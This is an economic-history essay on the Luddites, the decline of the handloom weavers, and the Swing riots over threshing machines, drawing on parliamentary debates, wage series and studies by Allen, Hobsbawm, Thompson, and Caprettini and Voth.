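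The House of Lords rejected the bill in a single afternoon, on 24 July. *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (Luddite Bicentenary, 2012) reprints the debate. Lord Lauderdale argued that a minimum wage would hurt the knitters, because employers would dismiss them in slack times instead of paying it. He compared banning cheap goods to outlawing worsted stockings in the belief that everyone would then wear silk. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, recommended "laisser faire" and said that Britain owed its lead in manufacturing to machinery, although the bill was about pay and shoddy stockings, not machinery.

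### Rawfolds and the killing of William Horsfall

After the repeal of 1809, shearing frames spread around Huddersfield. As trade declined, small master dressers who finished cloth by hand could not match the large mills on price, and some reluctantly bought frames themselves.

The croppers attacked these small workshops first. On 22 February 1812 about a hundred men with blackened faces smashed the shearing frames in workshops at Marsh and Crosland Moor. Their leader then called the roll by number. At Honley they broke a frame that its owner, James Brook, had already taken apart out of fear, but left his hand shears alone. By early April most of the small masters had dismantled their frames or lost them to attacks.

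The large mills were much harder to attack, though a crowd of about three hundred got into Joseph Foster's mill near Wakefield on 9 April and caused some £700 of damage. On the night of 11–12 April, about 150 men (University of Cambridge, 2012) attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Cartwright had protected the windows with flagstones and had soldiers sleeping inside. The attackers struck the doors with sledgehammers and axes under heavy fire, then retreated, leaving behind Samuel Hartley and John Booth, who died of their wounds. Neither was a cropper or worked elsewhere in the wool trade.

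Someone shot at Cartwright on 18 April and missed. Later that month gunmen killed William Horsfall, a mill owner from Marsden who had supposedly boasted that he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood. From then on the Yorkshire Luddites mostly raided houses for weapons.

In Lancashire and Cheshire, Luddites attacked power looms in the same weeks that crowds rioted over food prices. On 24 April they burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 looms.

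### Soldiers, the Act of 1812 and the York trials

Hobsbawm puts the force sent against the Luddites at 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to Portugal and Spain in 1808. Randall cites an estimate of 35,000, but roughly two-thirds of those were local militia.

Frame-breaking was already punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation, or exile to a penal colony, when the government proposed the death penalty in February 1812. The resulting *Frame Breaking Act* applied to anyone who forced their way into a building intending to destroy knitted goods or the frames that made them. It did not cover shearing frames. Lord Byron asked the House of Lords whether there was "not blood enough" in the penal code already. The town clerk of Nottingham wanted the attacks stopped, but he objected to the death penalty because his informants told him they would not give evidence that might hang a man.

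The Act became law in March, and the Midland attacks died down at about the same time. Fear of the Act may have contributed, but the attacks had also stopped in the spring of 1811, when frame-breaking was not yet a hanging offence. Short summer nights also gave the Luddites less cover. The men convicted at Nottingham that March had broken frames before the Act passed, so the court could sentence them to transportation but not to death.

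In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men, fourteen of them on one day, as Smith recounts in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*. Their crimes included the attack on Rawfolds and the murder of Horsfall. Scattered Luddite attacks continued in the Midlands until early 1817. The largest, in June 1816, did £6,000 of damage to John Heathcoat's lace factory at Loughborough.

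### The croppers' petition of 1817

In February 1817 croppers from the Leeds area petitioned the Commons for limits on the machines. They cited evidence that in 1806 Yorkshire had five gig mills and at most 100 pairs of shears worked by machinery. By 1817 it had 72 gig mills and 1,462 pairs. The croppers had also counted the men three times in six months, and Hansard printed the results.

| Date | No work | Some work | Full work | Total |
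|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1816 | 1,043 | 1,380 | 922 | 3,345 |
| 28 October 1816 | 1,166 | 1,352 | 860 | 3,378 |
| 3 February 1817 | 1,170 | 1,445 | 763 | 3,378 |

By February more than a third of the croppers had no work and fewer than a quarter had full work. The others averaged between 5 and 10 shillings a week. Few groups of displaced workers in this period left such precise figures, though the men who compiled them were asking for help and had reason to make them look bad. The figures also date from a severe post-war slump, which the petitioners blamed for the lack of jobs in other trades and which must have put some croppers out of work too. But the slump does not explain why the number of machine-driven shears rose almost fifteenfold.

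The croppers argued that machine finishing was neither better nor cheaper than hand finishing. That is hard to believe, because mill owners had kept buying the machines at the risk of arson and murder. The croppers' claim that the machines would not increase cloth sales at all was more convincing. Finishing was only one of many steps in making cloth, so savings there could not lower the price by much. Cheap finishing therefore created very little work for croppers, unlike cheap yarn, which had created work for handloom weavers.

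Viscount Lascelles, who presented the petition, had told the men not to expect much. Henry Brougham, a leading opposition MP, thought restricting machinery would be unwise and impossible, but he accepted that the displaced men could not find other work. He also thought it harsh that the law stopped skilled workers like them from emigrating. The House took no action.

### Bargaining, custom or hostility to machines?

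Hobsbawm called much machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", and the phrase fits the framework knitters well. Knitters found it hard to enforce a strike across dozens of villages, but a hosier who rented out hundreds of frames could not guard them all. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham described knitters striking against a firm whose workers mostly owned their frames. He thought breaking frames was probably the most effective tactic against the other firms, which rented theirs out.

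The phrase fits the croppers less well. They wanted the shearing frames gone, and higher pay would not have satisfied them. Hobsbawm put this kind of attack in a separate category, though he thought the workers still aimed to protect jobs and customary standards, not to stop technical progress in general.

In E. P. Thompson's view, Luddism in both trades came when Parliament was scrapping the laws that had protected workers and imposing free markets against their will. The order of events in Yorkshire supports this view. The croppers lost their statutory protection in 1809, and most of the shearing frames and all of the attacks on them came afterwards. Thompson wrote *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) partly to rescue people like the "Luddite cropper" from the condescension of later generations, and argued that their hopes made sense in light of their own experience.

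Thompson's argument fits Nottinghamshire less well. The knitters had no such sudden loss in 1811, and Roberts points out that none of their complaints was new. Roberts puts more weight on the pressures on village incomes as a whole, including enclosure, meagre poor relief and expensive food. Thompson also thought that Luddism came close to revolution. Randall, drawing on John Dinwiddy's work, accepts that Luddism became entangled with radical politics in the north in its later stages, but Dinwiddy found no sign of this in the east Midlands.

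### What the attacks won

Machinery may have created other work in the country as a whole in the long run, but that was little use to a cropper in Leeds in 1817 who had served a long apprenticeship in a trade that no longer had work for him. The old verdict that the Luddites only delayed cheaper goods leaves out this loss. The radical journalist William Cobbett made a similar case to the Luddites in 1816, when he told them that there could be no solid objection to machinery because an employer who saved on wages would spend the money on other work.

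The knitters won some pay rises. Besides the return to old prices in March 1811, some Nottingham hosiers agreed that November to pay 6*d.* more for a pair of black silk stockings. Hosiers in Derby made concessions within about a week of the first attacks in their county, and Roberts thinks this kept the trouble from spreading. But no one could force every hosier to pay the agreed rates, and those who paid less could undercut the others. Further talks in December failed to bring piece rates and frame rents back to their earlier levels, according to a history published by Murray State University.

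The finishers delayed the spread of the machines. In parts of Wiltshire they seem to have kept them out for more than ten years. In Yorkshire they cleared the frames from most of the small workshops in a few weeks, but the large mills kept theirs running, and by 1817 the county had more frames than ever. Employers may also have contributed to the delays. Many small masters disliked the machines because they were expensive and favoured bigger rivals, and Hobsbawm did not think it possible to separate this reluctance from their fear of the men.

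## Handloom weavers, 1780–1850

Power looms were still rare when Luddites in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked them in 1812. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and some 212,000 people who wove cotton by hand. Yet handloom weavers had already been complaining about their pay for years, and it kept falling for another two decades. They became the best-known victims of machinery in this period. Machines had also created many of their jobs, because cheap factory yarn drew people into handloom weaving from the 1780s onwards.

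### Cheap yarn and the rush to the loom

A weaver stretched one set of threads, the warp, along the loom and threw a shuttle from side to side to carry another thread, the weft, across them. Allen estimates that a good weaver managed about 100 throws a minute, but spent a third of his time setting up the loom and mending broken threads. In a working day of nine and a half hours he made about 12 yards of ordinary cotton for printing.

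Once spinning machines had ended the shortage of yarn, the trade ran short of looms and weavers. Radcliffe recalled that his neighbours repaired old barns and cart-houses, knocked windows through the blank walls and filled the buildings with looms. When they ran out of outbuildings, they built new cottages with loom-shops, and the money paid for labour each week rose to five times its old level. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, so many farm labourers left to become weavers that farmers had to raise wages. The cotton trade had about 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788 and 164,000 in 1801.

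Accounts differ on when weavers were well off. Radcliffe dated the end of their golden age to 1803, while the Hammonds put the best years between 1793 and 1814. Allen calculated weavers' earnings by subtracting the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's expenses and income from the price of a piece of cloth. By this measure, weavers of coarse cloth did very well around 1780, but by the late 1780s weavers earned about as much as building labourers. Their earnings rose sharply in the late 1790s and stayed higher than labourers' for most of the next twenty years.

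The figure of 40 shillings for a four-day week in the golden age, which some historians repeat, was probably the pay of the best weavers on the best cloth. One experienced weaver told a parliamentary committee in the 1830s that he had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797.

### Pay and numbers after 1806

The fullest figures come from the statistician George Wood, who published them in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce his series and combine it with counts of power looms from other sources.

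| Year | Handloom weavers | Their average weekly pay | Cotton factory workers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240*d.* | 90,000 | Few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | 107,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99*d.* | 126,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 75*d.* | 187,000 | – |
| 1833 | 213,000 | – | 208,000 | At least 100,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | 259,000 | – |
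| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 | – |

Factory workers, who at first were mostly spinners, earned 121*d.* a week in 1806 and 124*d.* in 1820. Over those years, handloom weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less.

Weighting each group's pay by its size gives an industry average of about 201*d.* in 1806, or (184 × 240 + 90 × 121) ÷ 274, and about 108*d.* in 1820, or (240 × 99 + 126 × 124) ÷ 366. Average pay in Britain's fastest-growing industry therefore fell by 46% in fourteen years. Almost all of the fall came from lower weavers' pay, since factory pay hardly changed and the factories' share of the workforce rose only from 33% to 34%.

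Wood's early numbers are rough. He counts exactly 240,000 weavers in every year from 1820 to 1831, which looks more like an assumption than a measurement. Hourly pay also fell further than weekly pay, because weavers were paid by the piece and worked longer to make up for falling rates. By the 1830s many worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

According to one set of accounts, a family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 23*s.* 4*d.* in 1820 and 12 shillings in 1833. After loom repairs, rent and similar costs, they had 46*s.* 9*d.* left for food, clothing and everything else in 1814, and 7*s.* 9*d.* in 1833.

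The select committee of 1834–35 measured the fall in weavers' pay by how much food it could buy. It calculated that a weaver's weekly pay in 1797–1804 could have bought 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat, and averaged the four to get 281 pounds. By 1818–25 the average was 103 pounds. John Maxwell, the MP who presented the weavers' case, told the Commons that the 281 pounds were all flour, nearly three times the amount a weaver could have bought. The average is a strange measure because potatoes dominate it, but its 63% fall is close to what the wage series show. Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820 whichever of the main price indices they use.

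### The slow spread of the power loom

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, built his first power loom after a conversation on holiday in 1784. It took two men to work it. Cartwright spent about £30,000 on improving the loom but never produced a profitable one. A fire destroyed a 400-loom mill that used his design.

William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, it laid about 35 weft threads a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But it made money because a mill could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and pay women less than handloom weavers earned. Thomas Johnson's dressing machine, patented in the same year, stiffened the warp with flour paste before it went on the loom, so that one weaver with an assistant could mind two looms. Later improvements raised the loom's speed to about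 65 threads a minute by 1820, 76 after 1822 and 100 by 1836.

Besides having lower costs, mills could promise a delivery date, whereas a manufacturer who used cottage weavers could not tell within two or three weeks when all his cloth would come back, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. Some manufacturers tried to match this by gathering hand weavers into supervised workshops. Power looms did little to improve the cloth, unlike spinning machines, which made much better yarn. As late as 1840, people doubted that machines would ever weave certain fabrics.

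Allen argues that the golden age brought about its own end, because weavers' high wages made a slow machine worth using. He tests this by calculating the profits of a hundred-loom mill at the average prices of 1800–14. With a dressing machine, looms laying 36 to 38 threads a minute, very close to the speed of Horrocks's loom, earned an acceptable return. If weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the looms would have needed to lay about 64 threads a minute to earn that return. Allen doubts that anyone would have paid for so much extra development before the loom earned any money.

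Evidence from Ulster gives some support to the argument that high wages led to the power loom. Power looms could weave linen with only small changes, yet linen manufacturers there still used hand weavers in the 1840s, when a man's labour cost about a shilling a day. They began to buy power looms in the 1850s, after death and emigration in the Famine had pushed wages up. This shows that wages affected when manufacturers bought an existing loom, but not that wages caused its invention. High pay explains Horrocks's success better than Cartwright's attempt, because most of Cartwright's spending came in the late 1780s, when, on Allen's own figures, weavers earned about as much as labourers.

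### Did power looms cause the fall in pay?

Acemoglu and Johnson treat the weavers as a clear case of machines reducing the demand for labour. The dates in their own table make this doubtful for the years before 1820. Pay fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820, but in 1820 there was still only one power loom for every seventeen hand weavers.

In 1820 the best power looms wove about as fast as a good hand weaver, but ran for 72 to 84 hours a week, while Allen assumes that a weaver worked 47.5. The 14,150 power looms could therefore have done the work of about 21,000 to 25,000 good weavers, roughly a tenth of the 240,000 hand weavers. The true share was probably somewhat higher, since many of the hand weavers were women and children who did not weave full time.

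The number of weavers is even stronger evidence that pay fell because the number of people looking for work grew faster than the work. Between 1806 and 1820, the number of weavers rose by 56,000 while their pay fell by more than half. If machines had been taking the work, the number of weavers should have fallen along with their pay.

Weaving was easy to take up because the work was quick to learn and a plain loom cost little. Davies Giddy, an MP who opposed a minimum wage for weavers in 1808, thought high pay had caused weavers' distress by attracting more people than the trade could support. Several MPs later blamed Irish migrants, who took up weaving when they reached the manufacturing towns. Irish migrants were already there by 1808, as HISCOD, a database of historical conflicts, lists many Irish among those arrested in that year's weavers' strike. None of the MPs gave figures, so it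 is hard to say how much Irish migration lowered pay compared with migration from English farms.

War reduced the demand for cloth. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and father of the later prime minister, told the Commons in 1808 that the main cause of distress was the closing of foreign markets, and that the masters suffered more from it than the men. Alexander Baring, a merchant banker, blamed the Orders in Council, Britain's restrictions on trade with Napoleon's Europe. Hansard records no mention of power looms in that debate.

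The Colne family's earnings fell by almost half when peace came, from 52 shillings in 1814 to 26*s.* 10*d.* in 1816. The wartime boom had collapsed and discharged soldiers were looking for work. Far too few power looms came into use in those two years to explain the fall.

Even a few machines can push down pay if their owners sell cloth cheaply enough to force down everyone else's prices. But Allen's costings suggest that until looms reached about 64 threads a minute, around 1820, a mill could not profitably undercut a hand weaver who earned a labourer's wage. Competition from mills may have helped to end the weavers' high pay, but it can hardly have pushed their pay below that of labourers before then.

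The power loom became much more important in the 1820s. Manufacturers installed more power looms during the trade boom of 1824 and 1825 than in any earlier years. Yet the Colne family earned about 19 shillings a week in the boom, less than the 25 shillings they had earned in the slump of 1819. Mills were now supplying the extra cloth that buyers wanted.

Estimates of the power loom's advantage over the hand loom vary widely. The historian David Landes repeats a claim that one boy with two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. Allen's speeds and hours imply about four times as much, the figure Maxwell also gave Parliament in 1835. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration, in a report later reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*, described the change to power looms as gradual but certain. It also blamed a general surplus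 of labour. The number of hand weavers did not begin to fall until 1832.

### Why weavers stayed

Handloom weaving paid less than factory work, yet 240,000 people stayed in it. Landes attributed this to the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not give up their independence for the discipline of better-paid factory work. Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), the main study of the Lancashire trade, gives more weight to the lack of other jobs. He argues that few could leave until factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts in the 1820s. Employment figures support his explanation. Cotton factories added only 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, so they could have employed only a fraction of the weavers even if every new job had gone to one.

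Most early factory workers were women and children, whom employers paid less and thought easier to manage. A weaver of forty-five might find places in a mill for his daughters but not for himself. In research published in 1989, John Lyons examined how Lancashire families responded to falling pay in weaving and how large a part women and children played in the new workforce. In 1835 Edward Baines, the MP for Leeds and father of the cotton historian of the same name, advised weavers to bring up their children in other trades. That might help the children, but their parents would lose their helpers at the loom.

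Some weavers asked for factory work and did not get it. Charles Hindley, an MP for a cotton district, complained in 1837 that weavers were applying to the mills without success while government agents arranged contracts there for farm labourers from elsewhere. He thought it unfair to tell weavers to enter the factories and then bring in others to compete with them.

Thompson accepted that weavers were poor, but objected to history that treats workers only as a labour force or as data for statistical series. He described a household in which small children wound thread, older ones checked the cloth or worked a second loom, and the mother wove between other tasks. They could talk or sing as they worked and eat when they chose. Entering a mill meant becoming "a servant or a 'hand'", and Thompson thought people resisted it until poverty left them no choice. This resistance probably explains why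 some weavers refused particular jobs in the 1820s and 1830s, but it explains much less about the years before 1820, when few such jobs existed.

### The first campaigns for a minimum wage

In 1800 Parliament passed the Cotton Arbitration Act. If a weaver and an employer disagreed about pay, each could name an arbitrator, and a magistrate decided if the arbitrators could not agree. The Act set no rates for the trade as a whole. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that weavers tried to have it amended but did not get the changes they wanted. They then asked for a legal minimum rate instead. Many employers supported them, blaming small masters with little capital, who cut piece rates to sell cheaply and forced others to follow.

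According to Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*, more than 130,000 people signed a petition for a minimum wage in 1807. In May 1808 the minister George Rose asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill. He undermined his own case by saying he was doing so because the weavers and their employers wanted it, not because he thought it right. The minimum would have applied to piece rates, so a slow weaver would still have earned less than a fast one.

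Almost every speaker opposed Rose's motion for a minimum rate. Giddy said it would tempt parents to train more children as weavers. Spencer Perceval, the chancellor of the exchequer, said it would create no more work and that employers would keep only the best men. The two objections were compatible, because a higher rate would have attracted people to the trade while reducing the number employers wanted. But neither man offered the weavers anything else, and Rose withdrew his motion.

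Weavers around Manchester went on strike within days. The strikers took shuttles from people who kept working, cut unfinished cloth from their looms and stopped carriers delivering finished pieces. A crowd freed some arrested strikers and set fire to the gaol. HISCOD nevertheless describes the strike as largely peaceful, considering that many thousands took part.

The weavers petitioned again in 1809. Giddy wanted the House to dismiss the petition at once, and compared wages set by law to the price limits in France under Robespierre. Hansard records that Rose suggested letting magistrates set the rates, as they already did for some silk weavers. The House received the petition but did nothing with it. In 1813 Parliament repealed the wage clauses of 1563.

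### The attacks of April 1826

Weavers struck again in 1818, along with spinners, hatters and coal miners. *Tyranny, Work and Politics* argues that these strikes were about more than wage cuts and high prices.

The largest attack on power looms came during the depression that followed the financial crisis of late 1825. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* estimates that 60,000 of the 150,000 people in east Lancashire were handloom weavers, and that between half and three-quarters of them had too little work or none. Those in work earned 5 to 8 shillings a week. Turner's *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver* reports that 76 people entered the Blackburn workhouse in one week of April 1826, bringing its total to 678. By then, some of the merchants who had once supplied Blackburn's cottage weavers had invested in their own factories.

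From 24 to 27 April crowds went through the district breaking power looms. The Open University's account says they meant to spare people and other property, and interprets the attacks as a message to a government that had ignored their petitions. They may also have had a simpler motive, since the power looms were competing with the weavers for what little work there was, and breaking them might have brought some of it back.

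### The wage-board bill of 1835

A Commons committee heard evidence on the weavers' petitions in 1834 and 1835. It attributed their distress to machinery, wartime taxes, changes to the currency that made those taxes heavier, exports of British yarn to foreign weavers, and competition among employers working for low profits. The committee, which nominally had 67 members, voted fifteen to ten to recommend legal regulation of wages.

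The resulting bill came from John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and MP for Oldham. Boards in each district would have set piece rates that every employer there had to pay. Supporters stressed that respectable manufacturers, not the government, would set the rates. Maxwell asked the Commons for permission to introduce the bill in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Hand-loom Weavers*.

Maxwell mainly argued that weavers could not find other work. Farming already had too many workers, and unions in other trades kept newcomers out to protect their own wages. He also pointed out that Parliament protected landowners and distillers from foreign competition, and asked why it could not protect weavers. William Gillon described the bill as a way to reduce the damage while Parliament lowered taxes. Parliament had recently voted £20 million to compensate slave owners in the West Indies, and Gillon offered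 to support the same sum for the weavers. He also argued that low pay made weavers work longer, which produced too much cloth and lowered their pay further.

Charles Poulett Thomson, president of the Board of Trade, replied for the government that none of the committee's five causes would disappear if Parliament fixed wages. William Clay claimed that weavers were not much worse off than other labourers, because a family could earn about 25 shillings a week. The Colne family had not earned that much since 1821.

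John Bowring, a free trader with many weavers in his constituency, made the fullest case against the bill. He argued that if the legal rate was 10 shillings, a starving man who could find work only at 9 would take it. Magistrates had fixed pay for the silk weavers of Spitalfields in London until Parliament repealed the law, and much of the trade had moved to places with cheaper labour. At Lyons in France, an agreed list of rates broke down within a week and ended in street fighting. Bowring also said that a minimum wage would draw capital away from hand weaving and encourage manufacturers to use power looms.

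This last objection was serious by 1835, and Allen's calculations support it, since more expensive hand weaving made power looms more profitable. It would have been much less serious in 1808, when Horrocks's loom was slow and few mills had one. The Spitalfields example is weaker because its law covered only part of the trade. Fielden's boards would have covered every district, though work could still have moved to wherever the local board set the lowest rates.

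Bowring proposed other ways to help the weavers. He wanted to repeal the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, to make food cheaper. He also wanted lessons in design, and local tribunals to settle disputes and publish the usual rates without enforcing them. Above all, he wanted weavers to move to power-loom mills. The Commons voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce the bill. Parliament did not create boards with the power to set minimum pay until 1909.

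### The royal commission and the end of the trade

In July 1837 the Commons voted for a royal commission on the weavers, against the wishes of Poulett Thomson, who thought it would raise false hopes. By December the commission had not sent out any investigators. Fielden told the House about a survey of 876 weaving families in Manchester. In Hansard's report of his figures, their 1,740 looms brought in £332 a week, or less than 4 shillings a loom. After rent, fuel, soap and candles, each person had about 1½*d.* a day for food and clothing. One of Manchester's MPs agreed that distress was worse than in earlier years, but blamed a slump in the American market, and said the number of unemployed families in one part of the town had fallen from 275 to 76 since August. Fielden warned that such indifference was why working people were demanding the vote, a demand that soon became the Chartist movement.

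The *Instructions from the Central Board of the Hand-Loom Weavers' Inquiry Commission*, issued to the investigators in about 1838, name four commissioners, including the economist Nassau Senior and the banker Samuel Jones Loyd. Their report of 1841 did not recommend a minimum wage. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, the commissioners concluded that the best way to help weavers was to help them leave a decaying trade, and that individuals and charities should do this more than the government. Encouraging weavers to leave was sensible because the power loom was still improving, but a family with 1½*d.* a day for each person could not easily pay for a move or for training. The government had already shown, with the farm labourers Hindley complained about, that it could arrange such moves when it wished.

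The inquiry also heard that the power loom had put comparatively few cotton handlooms out of use, because trade had expanded so much. Wood's series suggests otherwise. It shows 105,000 fewer weavers in 1839 than in 1831, with 53,000 left by 1847 and about 3,000 by 1862.

Thompson believed that the trade declined mainly because weavers died, some of them early from poverty, and few new people joined. Other historians dispute this, and there has been little archival research on weavers' deaths. The speed of the decline suggests that many weavers left the trade. If 3% of the 135,000 weavers of 1839 had died each year and nobody had joined or left, about 106,000 would have remained in 1847, twice Wood's count. Cotton factories took on 72,000 more workers between 1839 and 1850, but the totals do not show how many were former weavers and how many were weavers' children.

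## Threshing machines, the Swing riots and the Poor Law of 1834

Threshing was the main winter work of farm labourers in the grain counties of southern and eastern England. When machines took it over, many labourers had only parish relief to turn to. They had few mills nearby, whereas a Lancashire handloom weaver in the late 1830s could at least hope that a mill would hire his children. In 1830 the labourers began the Swing riots, the largest wave of rural unrest in modern English history. In 1832 the government appointed the commission whose report led to the Poor Law of 1834.

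### Threshing by hand and by machine

Threshing loosens the grain from the husk. Labourers did it in barns by beating the crop with a flail, a wooden handle with a stick that swung from its end. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) reports that threshing brought in up to half of a labourer's winter income. A Canterbury landowner said that in his parish, which had no machines, 23 barns provided work for at least 15 men until May.

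Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but farmers bought more threshers after 1810 as prices fell and the machines improved. A horse-driven thresher raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one tenfold. With a horse-driven machine, three people could have done the work of the fifteen men at Canterbury, and farmers often used women and boys to operate the machines. Threshers finished in weeks what had kept labourers busy for months, according to Caprettini and Voth, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019).

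Labourers in the south were already poor. Boyer reports that day labourers' real wages in fifteen southern grain counties fell by 19% between 1767–70 and 1795 and then hardly changed until 1824. Their wives had lost their spinning work. Farmers had also switched more land to grain, which needed many workers at harvest and few in winter.

Caprettini and Voth compared the spread of threshing machines with unemployment in parish returns from 1834. They report winter unemployment of 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. These figures are probably the increase from summer to winter, because average winter unemployment in their data was 12.8% and the average seasonal increase was 5.5 percentage points. The machines made no difference to summer unemployment, as one would expect if they replaced only winter work.

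### The riots of 1830–31

The first riots broke out in Kent in August 1830. They spread through Sussex, Hampshire and Wiltshire, into East Anglia and parts of the Midlands, and peaked in November. Labourers broke threshing machines, burned haystacks and farmhouses, and demanded money, food and higher wages. In some places they drove out the overseers who ran poor relief. In the second half of 1830, labourers attacked 514 threshing machines.

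Farmers, landowners and clergymen received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", a name that may refer to the swinging stick of the flail. Historians have identified only a few of the writers, including a hostler in Hampshire, a weaver in Norfolk and a straw-plait manufacturer in Suffolk.

Estimates of the number of riots range from about 2,800 to just over 3,000, depending partly on the dates covered. Troops eventually put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most to transportation.

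*Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) finds little sign that anyone organised the riots for a political purpose. Farm labourers had no union, and the unrest moved along the main roads as people saw or heard what their neighbours had done. After asking about the causes, the Poor Law commissioners attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the other 110 to agitators or beer shops. Bad harvests in the late 1820s had made matters worse.

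### Testing whether the machines caused the riots

No one counted threshing machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830. They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, most for farms with a machine or from makers who listed their customers. They added machines described in the Board of Agriculture's county surveys, then matched all the machines with a catalogue of the riots across 9,674 parishes.

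Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6% of the others. After adjusting for population density, farm employment, distance from the first riots and other differences, Caprettini and Voth found that each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

This correlation could understate or overstate the machines' effect. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or parishes with machines may have differed in some other way that caused riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where farmers used machines but had no influence of its own on riots, and chose soil. Early machines were worth using only for wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils because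 heavy clay held water and was hard to work.

Parishes with only heavy soil had half as many recorded threshing machines as those with no heavy soil. They also had fewer riots, averaging under 0.2 compared with over 0.4. Yet parishes with heavy and light soil had similar population densities, spending on poor relief and shares of land under grain. They had also had similar amounts of unrest before 1830, when there were fewer machines to attack.

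Caprettini and Voth estimate that one extra threshing machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, using only the differences in machine numbers that soil explains. Taken literally, this is implausible, since only 3.5% of parishes had three or more riots. The estimate is so high mainly because the study counts machines from newspaper advertisements, which missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 (11%) of them. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is roughly 0.7 riots per real machine.

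The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through machines. Wheat farms may have had a longer slack season than other grain farms, which could have made their labourers angrier even without machines. Similar relief spending and the lack of earlier unrest are evidence against this explanation, although riots of any kind were rare before 1830. Machines were very probably an important cause, but the size of their effect is much less certain.

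Caprettini and Voth measured each parish's distance from the closest of fifteen manufacturing centres and split the parishes into a nearer and a farther half. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half, probably because labourers who lost their threshing work could move to a town. The link was stronger in districts where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. These comparisons do not use the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. The enclosure result is also harder to explain, because Boyer cites research showing that few farm labourers had common rights and that the south-east had little open common left by 1750.

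An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that farmers in the riot areas adopted less new technology, and inventors there patented less, for decades afterwards. Caprettini and Voth left this result out of the published article, so it is weak evidence that the rioters held back the spread of machines.

### The election of 1831

The riots came between two general elections. After the election of summer 1830, the Whigs formed a government committed to parliamentary reform, which meant giving seats to the industrial cities and the vote to more property owners. Their bill won a Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that was in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs and their Radical allies increased their share of English seats from 42.9% to 56.6%.

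Aidt and Franck asked whether the riots had frightened voters into supporting reform. They counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared election results there with earlier ones. One extra riot raised the Whig share by 0.47 percentage points. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect, and the riots did not predict how the same constituencies had voted in 1830, before the unrest.

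The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so this estimate implies a gain of about 4.5 points, a third of the actual 13.7-point rise. Aidt and Franck put the share at about half. Without those 4.5 points, the Whigs would still have won 52% of English seats.

Aidt and Franck also conclude that the Whigs would not have won their majority without the riots, but that conclusion requires a larger effect. They matched constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that had one or none, and found a difference of about 14 points. They also used travel time from Sevenoaks, where they place the first riots, to predict the number of riots in each constituency. This gave an effect of 2.53 points per riot, or 24 points in the average constituency, which is considerably more than the whole swing to the Whigs.

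Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the estimates based on travel time are so large because they treat each riot as having the same effect everywhere. He rejects the claims that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill and that fear of revolution swayed voters. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize*, themselves found that violence in towns had some influence on how MPs voted in March 1831, but rural unrest had none. The riots probably won the Whigs some seats, but the evidence that they decided the election is weak.

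The rioters gained nothing directly from the reform of 1832, which did not give farm labourers the vote. However, the government set up an inquiry into poor relief after the riots.

### How allowances worked

Under a bread scale of the Speenhamland type, a parish might guarantee a man the price of three large loaves a week, plus one and a half more for each of his wife and children. A couple with three children needs nine loaves. If the man earns 8 shillings a week, the parish pays the following allowance.

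| Family | Loaf costs 1*s.* | Loaf costs 1*s.* 4*d.* |
|---|---|---|
| Three children | Needs 9*s.*; parish pays 1*s.* | Needs 12*s.*; parish pays 4*s.* |
| Four children | Needs 10*s.* 6*d.*; parish pays 2*s.* 6*d.* | Needs 14*s.*; parish pays 6*s.* |

If a farmer raised the man's wage to 9 shillings or cut it to 7, the parish would lower or raise its payment by a shilling, and the family's income would stay the same.

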